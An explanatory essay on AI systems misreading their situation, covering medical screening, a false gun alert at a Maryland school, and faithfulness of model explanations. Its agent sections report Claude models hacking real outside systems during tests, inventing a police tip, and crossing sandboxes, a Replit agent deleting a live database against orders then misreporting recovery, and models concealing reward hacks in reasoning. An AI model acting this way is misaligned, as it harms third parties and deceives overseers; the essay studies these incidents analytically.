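Rejecting a blurred picture is a sensible way to avoid a wrong diagnosis, but the system's designers had judged the rule by its effect on accuracy rather than on patients. Each rejection meant that a patient had to make a journey and perhaps lose a day's wages.

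Google's team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists reviewed each rejected picture alongside the patient's records and referred only patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients unnecessary trips without requiring the model to read lower-quality pictures.

The system's accuracy held up in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites. It detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for specialists who checked the same pictures, and it raised false alarms about as often as they did. Poor lighting and long journeys had therefore reduced the system's usefulness more than its accuracy. The trial, which Google helped to fund, excluded people whose eyes could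 not be photographed, so its figures do not cover every patient who came to a clinic.

Google's system has also done well in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537. The system found 97.0 per cent of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4 per cent of the other patients. It graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy. Google employees were among the researchers, but the random sample from routine use makes this stronger evidence than a laboratory test.

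The Hospitalist reports an American comparison in which 42.5 per cent of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, against 14.5 per cent from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. A hospital that buys an accurate model without training its staff to take the photographs may get far fewer usable results than the published figures suggest.

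Chatbots that answer medical questions also depend on what their users tell them. In the laboratory they identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy, but volunteers who consulted them did worse than people who used a Google search, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The article attributes this to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. A worried person may not know which symptoms to mention, whereas a test question usually includes all the relevant ones.

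### A bag of crisps at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Maryland while he waited for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert, a security company, makes software that searches camera footage for guns, and the software flagged him as a threat. Allen told WMAR that police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

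People had already recognised the mistake 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The timeline below combines Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) with details from Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

| Time | Who | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Images that the software had flagged | Passed the alert on |
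| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative | The same alert | Found no threat and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | The original alert; she apparently missed the cancellation | Reported it to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

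Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to a combination of Allen's hand movements, the object's position and how it reflected light. According to a lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent. It searched for objects that resembled guns, and nothing in Omnilert's description suggests that it took account of what the students were doing. The three reviewers saw within two minutes that there was no threat.

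The Kenwood reviewers gave the right answer, but it never reached the armed officers. The principal's notifications were meant only to keep her informed, but she could still act on them. The inspector general found that users could overlook a cancellation when they enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone, and that school procedures let cancelled alerts reach the police as active threats. The Austin school bus case was different because the remote agent gave the car a wrong answer.

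Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. This is true of the software up to 7:06, but the design of an alert system also includes how it shows that an alert is over. A cancellation that covered or replaced the picture would have been much harder for the principal to miss.

According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they passed on over two years required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flags, that leaves 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. Some of the other alerts concerned replica weapons or objects worth checking, so not all of them were mistakes. An officer who hears only that someone has a weapon has no way to know that officers seldom find one after such an alert.

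The district announced new training about a week after the incident, The Baltimore Banner reported, and the inspector general later recommended changes to the notification procedures. On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. The students allege in their complaint that the schools had "no standards or protocols" to protect them against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They want a court to stop the district and the police from using the system until better checks and training are in place.

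Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it could also cause it to miss real guns. In another lawsuit against Omnilert, a student alleges that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. No court has ruled on that claim. Fixing the failure at Kenwood after 7:06 would not have required this trade-off, because a clearer cancellation would have protected Allen without making the software less likely to detect a gun.

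## Do language-model agents misjudge the situation they are in?

The car-wash questions showed that a large language model can have a fact and still not apply it. Training on text about football practice, snacks and false alarms might help a model make fewer mistakes than the gun-detection software at Kenwood High School, but it would not rule them out. When a chatbot makes such a mistake, a person can ignore its bad advice. But a language-model agent can run programs, edit files and fill in web forms, so it may act on the mistake before anyone notices.

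### What an agent has to go on

An agent's general knowledge comes from training, but it has to work out its present situation from the text and images in its context window, including its instructions, the files it opens and the results its tools return. As it reasons, the agent writes down some of its inferences and then reads them as further input. On a long task, the context window fills up and a summary replaces the older text. The summary may include an early guess without the evidence for it.

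A live database and a practice copy can return identical answers to a query, so an agent often relies on its instructions to know which one it is using. If the instructions are wrong, it has to notice that the tool results don't fit them. Suppose an instruction makes an agent 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 999 to 1. It then finds seven independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together they favour reality by a factor of 3⁷ = 2,187, so the probability that the systems are real is

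2,187 / (2,187 + 999) ≈ 0.69.

After ten such signs it is 98 per cent. So the signs should outweigh even a firm false instruction fairly quickly, if they are independent. They are not independent in a well-made simulation, because its designers fake many realistic details at once.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines four incidents in which the models got into real outside systems. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no person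 taking part and without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products.

During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package in a public library. When it found bot protection on the library's sign-up page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the library was real, and then concluded that the library was probably simulated. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software, but the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It then entered one company's live database.

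The test environment automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting. The model then ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also a reply that seemed too fast for a real connection, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company.

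Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile got into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

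### Did the models lack the facts or disregard them?

In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the news site Forkast reported. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) In September it revised this view and called the behaviour misaligned, because the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm.

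There is a good case for the first description. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the environment accidentally misled the model, and the model believed it. Anthropic's July report notes that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that anything is real.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way during the incident. For results from the period when the research model was weighing whether its system was real, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent. These large gaps don't prove bias by themselves, because the fresh copies didn't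 see the earlier context. That context included the false statement about internet access, which could account for part of the difference.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure had dropped to about 15 per cent by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package. The false statement had been present throughout and signs that the situation was real had been accumulating, so neither can explain the drop, which probably came from the model's commitment to its plan.

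The clearest way to tell whether missing context or bad priorities caused a model's behaviour is to supply the missing fact and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this by editing the transcripts at a point just before a harmful step and rerunning the models from there.

| Model | What the researchers added | Re-runs that acted on outside systems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
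| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. It lacked the fact that nobody had authorised the attack, and it mostly stopped once it had that information. This looks like missing context, but the model could easily have supplied that context itself. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether the permission covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had no such permission.

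With Mythos 5, by contrast, the added signs raised the share of re-runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it acted on outside systems about as often as before. It did abandon its original route when a line of text stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, although in 22 per cent of re-runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore recognised the possibility of real harm but gave it too little weight until it became a certainty. A careful person would have stopped much earlier, since being wrong would harm strangers and stopping would mean losing only a test score.

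These re-runs have a weakness: each starts partway through a task, so the model may just be continuing what it was already doing. That momentum has a large effect. A reminder to stay within the named systems made Mythos 5 stop 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. An agent can therefore be given the relevant instruction and fail to follow it a few steps later.

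### How much of the blame belongs to the test

BTW Media argues against asking whether a model can infer that a system is real, because a properly isolated test would never let the model reach a real system. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The set-up also pushed the models towards the harm by giving them tasks that had become impossible and, in one case, a broken command for giving up. In every re-run where the researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns of losing its target.

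This kind of behaviour can also occur without the false statement about internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

As in the Tempe crash, no single cause explains what happened. The faulty set-up explains why the models could reach real systems in all four incidents, and it mostly explains the case of the early Opus 4.6, which tried to quit. For Opus 4.7, the main problem was an unchecked assumption about permission. Anthropic's word, "misaligned", describes Mythos 5 better than "contextual failure", which fits only in the sense that the model ignored relevant facts. More facts in the prompt might not have helped much.

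### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, in another Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

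Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model broke none of the more specific rules. The page gave it all the information it needed, and any language model can explain why inventing a witness statement is wrong. But it missed the social meaning of its action, treating the form as practice material when detectives and a grieving family were on the other end.

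Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the false tip among several kinds of incident that had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking cases. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that in another, agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. This explanation doesn't fit the false tip well, since nothing was blocking the model.

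Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it has checked its monitoring. This protects outsiders from tests, but customers use agents to act on real websites. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, and adds that vague tasks also come up every day in real use.

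### A deleted database in ordinary use

The best-known case outside a test happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit, and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

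The agent said that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". A model's explanation of its behaviour may not reflect what produced it, but if this one is roughly right, the agent misread the state of the database, which was a contextual failure. It also disregarded an instruction that applied whether or not the database was empty. The design let the agent experiment directly on live data, which made both errors damaging. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage even when an agent is wrong about which environment it is in.

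Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. The Replit case gives some reason to doubt this, since it arose during routine programming, and so do Anthropic's own later experiments. In simulated software tasks that an agent could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox (the closed area in which it was meant to work), Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent. The figure was 15 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and zero for Claude Mythos 5.1.

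The researchers chose impossible tasks, and the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents go wrong for customers. All simulated tests also share a limitation, which is that a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right. In a re-creation of the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were fake. It is uncertain whether they would have acted the same way on the real internet.

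### Do agents ask before they act?

Many of these incidents might have ended harmlessly if the agent had asked a question such as "Is this company part of the exercise?" When Anthropic replayed key moments of the incident involving Opus 4.7, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission, even in its reasoning, in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs.

To ask a useful question, an agent must notice that information is missing and work out what it is. *QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, tests the second skill. Each problem lacks exactly one necessary fact, and the model must choose the question that would supply it. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve a problem when given all the facts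 could still fail to identify which fact was missing.

Agents also have trouble noticing that information is missing. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues replaced detailed bug reports with vague summaries and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the details. Agents that asked questions performed up to 74 per cent better than agents that could not. But the models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, were poor at telling vague reports from complete ones, so they often didn't know when to ask. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

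An agent that asked about everything would be useless. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *h* > *q*,

where *p* is the probability that the agent's assumption is wrong, *h* is the harm if it acts on a wrong assumption, and *q* is the cost of the question. Suppose a question takes two minutes of someone's time. If a wrongly renamed file takes five minutes to put right, the agent should ask only when it is more than 40 per cent likely to be wrong. If a deleted database takes 5,000 minutes to rebuild, it should ask when the probability is above 0.04 per cent. The same degree of doubt can make a question a nuisance in one case and essential in the other.

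Training can make an agent more likely to misjudge its situation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. For the second, it left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Because it made both changes at once, we can't tell from the comparison how much harm the penalty on questions did.

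## Can an explanation show that a system has misread its situation?

Replit's coding agent gave empty query results as its reason for deleting a live database. If this explanation is accurate, engineers know what the agent misread and can work on that, but if the agent made it up afterwards, they may fix the wrong thing. An explanation can help people find a contextual failure only if it is faithful and can include the information that the system lacked, ignored or misread.

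### Four ways to explain a decision

Some models are simple enough for a person to read, such as a short list of if-then rules or the additive pneumonia model whose asthma graph looked wrong to doctors. A reader can explain a prediction by following the rules until one applies, or by adding up the contributions on the graphs. This explanation is always faithful because it is the calculation itself.

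Most modern networks contain millions or billions of learned numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. Engineers can instead use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. One common method uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a vehicle ahead will move into the next lane. It uses two features: the vehicle points towards that lane (A), and its wheels are turned that way (B). The output is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The amount that A adds depends on whether B is already present. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. If it joins B, it raises the output from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. The Shapley value is the average gain over all the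 orders in which the features can arrive:

A: (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45

B: (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

The two shares add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Separately, the features would add 0.30 and 0.20. The other 0.30 arises because they occur together, and the formula splits it equally between them.

A model usually needs a value for every input, so to calculate its output "without A", engineers have to substitute another value for A, such as the average, and the shares depend on which value they choose. The number of combinations also doubles with each added feature. The pneumonia data had 46 facts about each patient, which makes 2⁴⁶ combinations, or about 70 trillion, so programs estimate the shares from a sample. For pictures, engineers often draw a heat map that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

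A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. To find one, a program searches for the input closest to the real one for which the model gives a different answer. If a car brakes whenever the lane-change model's output exceeds 0.50, one counterfactual is that it would not have braked if the other vehicle's wheels had been straight, because the output would have been 0.40. Another is that it would not have braked if the vehicle had pointed straight ahead. Both are true, so someone has to choose which to give. People seem to find such explanations easy to follow. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviews an experiment in which explaining why a car had not done something else improved people's understanding more than other kinds of explanation did.

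Finally, a language model can write its own reasons, usually before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it comes with the weakest guarantee. The model has learned to write the sort of reasons people give, and nothing in its design ensures that its answer follows from them.

### Facts that the model never received

Suppose the vehicle in the Shapley example is on a tow truck's hook. It will go wherever the tow truck goes, so the output of 0.90 may be badly wrong. The attribution still gives 0.45 to the vehicle's direction and 0.35 to its wheels. The hook gets no credit because it was never an input and so could not change the output. An engineer could add a line to the explanation giving the hook a share of zero, but the vehicle's colour, which is irrelevant, would also get zero, so a reader could not tell from the shares that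 the hook matters.

Better formulas cannot solve this problem. A program calculates an attribution or a counterfactual from the model and its inputs, so it will produce the same explanation for any two situations that give the model the same inputs. The route planner that could not detect floods would explain its answer the same way on a dry day and on a flood day.

A person can sometimes notice what an explanation leaves out. Someone who knows about towing might read that the prediction was based on direction and wheels, and ask whether anything was pulling the vehicle. But this depends on the person's own knowledge, so it works worst in situations that nobody has thought about.

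Explanations are more useful when the model received a fact but didn't use it or misread it. If a closure sign is in plain view but has no weight in the explanation, an engineer can see that the model didn't use it. If the explanation for a prediction refers to a bicycle when the object is a woman on foot, anyone looking at the scene can spot the mistake. Investigators of the Tempe crash did much the same when they read the labels that Uber's software had recorded second by second. Those labels were the actual inputs to the software's predictions, but explanations added to a network afterwards need testing before anyone relies on them.

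### Testing heat maps

Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained image network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a heat map that reflected what it had learned should have changed. In the other, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and compared their heat maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

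Some methods passed, including one that measures how much the output responds to each pixel. But the maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the network's higher layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Such a map might outline a bird and persuade people that the network had based its output on the bird, even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

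A method can pass these tests and still fail to expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in training images, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the trained networks relied on these shortcuts. They then tested whether attributions and two other kinds of explanation would reveal the shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for the blur, which has no single spot for an attribution map to highlight. Some attributions also pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not use it.

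These conditions closely resemble those of a real contextual failure, since engineers rarely know in advance which cue a network has learned to use. The network that recognised hospitals from their X-rays could do so from most parts of the image, so a heat map highlighting the metal token would have exposed only part of the problem. Once engineers suspect a particular cue, they can test it more reliably by editing it out and seeing whether the answer changes.

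### Do reasoning models state what influenced them?

Researchers have run a similar test on the reasons that language models give for their answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its stated reasons mention the hint.

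Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned an undeserved reward. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

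A hint is a kind of shortcut, so these results suggest that reading a model's reasons is an unreliable way to find the shortcuts it uses. The reasons still have some value, because a long calculation is hard to do without writing down the steps, even though a model can use a hint without any working. Faithfulness is also hard to define precisely. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that cautions against treating an unmentioned influence as conclusive evidence about a model's reasoning. Both models that Chen and colleagues tested are also now old.

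A model's written reasoning can help show that it misread its situation. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, investigators learned from Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning that it had noticed signs of being on the real internet, then dismissed them. Written descriptions are weaker evidence that a model has perceived something, since models in Asadi and colleagues' tests confidently described pictures that nobody had attached.

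### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some experimental driving systems now write reasons for their decisions too. They use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a path for the car to follow. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia model that writes a short reason, for example that the car will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane, and then plans about six seconds of driving.

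Training a model to give better reasons can make them a worse guide to what it does. Nvidia wanted its driving model's reasons to match its driving, so it wrote a program that translated each path into simple motions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compared these with the text. A small version of the model scored 0.62 out of 1 for consistency after learning from examples. Nvidia then rewarded it for giving reasons that another AI model judged close to a reference answer. The score for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. Consistency rose to 0.85 only when Nvidia rewarded it as well.

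A stated reason can match an action without having caused it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that some designs produce the text and the car's path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. For example, both may respond to a red light and so agree, even if the text has no effect on the car.

Researchers can test whether a model's text influences its planned path by replacing the text and seeing whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this at Uber's AV Labs with three models in a driving simulator. One of them, ORION, appeared to be the most faithful. When it gave itself an instruction to accelerate at low speeds, its path agreed 96.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive along an empty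 road, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. The meaning of the text apparently did not cause this change, because shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the path by almost as much, 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

The paths of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, matched its reasons less often, but the meaning of the text affected them strongly. When the road was empty and the researchers inserted text about a car ahead, the model drove 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. They also placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the false claim that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model wrote its own reasons. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect.

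Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off. If the reasons control the car, a wrong reason can cause a crash. If they don't, a wrong reason can't cause a crash, but nobody can use the reasons to explain what the car did.

It is uncertain how much the text influences Alpamayo 1.5 on real roads. The simulator's images differ from those the model learned from, which probably weakens its vision and gives the text more influence, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving and found that changing the meaning of the model's reasons moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking out its cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no measurable influence when the model had its camera images or a record of its own recent motion. Reasons for emergency braking, turning and accelerating then produced nearly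 identical paths. The simulator's unfamiliar images cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Manalu and colleagues found an effect on real footage in the format that Nvidia designed the model for. The results may differ because the groups inserted the text differently or chose different scenes.

Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images. In every case they examined, the new reasons no longer described the removed object as present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the scene. But the paths did not always follow the new reasons. In unedited scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's text described going left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 cases, about what chance would produce. For another model, AutoVLA, the path matched the text in 187 of 202 cases.

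The figure of 71 probably makes Alpamayo look worse than it is, because the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended, and a bend in the road can change that side. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo's stated plan was to move left around a bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it.

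### Comparing the reasons with the scene

Yu and colleagues collected 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and the accompanying paths. Human annotators first judged whether each reason was accurate, safe and coherent, without looking at the path. A third of the reasons failed, and 43 of the 50 failures misdescribed the scene. One reason, for example, placed a car directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 75 reasons about staying in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to everyday driving.

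Written reasons can expose a misreading to someone who can compare them with the scene. But a wrong description does not prove that the car acted on it. Most of the cars that misdescribed the scene still planned a safe path. Eight of the 50 paths with unreliable reasons were unsafe (16 per cent), compared with nine of the 100 with reliable reasons (9 per cent), but these numbers are too small to establish a real difference.

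A mismatch between a reason and a path was a clearer warning. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths (27 per cent) were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74 (3 per cent). The best automatic check used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it the car's position relative to its lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the other 74 pairs. Such a check can be useful even if the text never influenced the path, just as a pilot can infer from two disagreeing instruments that something is wrong.

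People had already removed the inaccurate reasons before this test, though, and no one would do that for a car on the road. If a model misreads the scene and bases both its text and its path on the misreading, the two will agree and the check will miss the error. In Phoenix, a model might have written that the pickup was driving away to one side and then planned its path accordingly.

A stricter check would also compare the text with the images. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, a critic, to check whether the description fits the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the path carries out the plan. They had compared Alpamayo's answers to 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that its paths often improved even when its reasons stayed the same or got worse.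 When they used the critic's scores as a reward in training, their planner responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare situations that they had edited into the images. They acknowledge that a model could pass all the critic's checks and still choose its path by a process other than the reasoning it gives.

### What explanations do to passengers

Passengers hear a car's explanations only once, during the ride, whereas engineers can study them for weeks. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) studied how passengers react when explanations reveal that the car has misidentified something. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations that hid any errors, for example by calling every cyclist, car and van a "vehicle". On the other two, it named things specifically, and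 5 per cent of what it perceived was wrong on one ride and 50 per cent on the other. The errors never affected the driving. Passengers then rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

| Explanations | Wrong explanations | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

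Revealing many errors made passengers significantly more anxious than revealing few. The feeling of safety was practically the same with vague explanations (4.89 and 4.93), so the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that they lowered it. One mistake in 22 explanations did little harm, so giving specific explanations carries little risk for a car that perceives its surroundings well.

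Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations on 232 people, who watched short videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine situations in three versions with identical driving. In the first version the car explained itself correctly, for example by saying that it was braking for a pedestrian. In the second it gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist. In the third it got both wrong and said that it was changing lanes for a cyclist. Average confidence in the car's driving ability was 5.16 out of 10 when the explanation was right, 3.68 when only the reason was wrong, and 2.84 when both were wrong. Confidence fell further when doing what the car said would have caused a crash. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 24, and none of them was in a car.

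Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when the explanation was wrong, even though the driving had not changed. The lower ratings may have been reasonable, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may predict her movements wrongly the next time, as Uber's software did in Tempe. But this holds only if the explanation reflected what the car had perceived. Passengers have no way to tell whether it did, and if a separate program had merely written a plausible sentence, the mistake would be no evidence about the driving.

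Vague explanations would keep passengers calm, but they would also hide early signs of a perception fault from people who could act on them. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do little after learning that the car mistook a bus for a van. Remote helpers and developers can use that information, as Omeiza and colleagues point out, so a company could record the details for them and tell passengers less. Passengers may not want constant commentary anyway. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted explanations for emergencies and near-crashes more than for ordinary driving.

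### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Unlike passengers, who can only react to a car's mistakes, doctors and other professionals can overrule a model. In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also provided heat maps.

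The researchers then gave doctors models with deliberate biases, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the doctors' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The maps did contain the clue doctors needed, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the disease. A faithful explanation can expose a shortcut and still fail to protect patients, because a busy doctor has to notice the clue and understand it.

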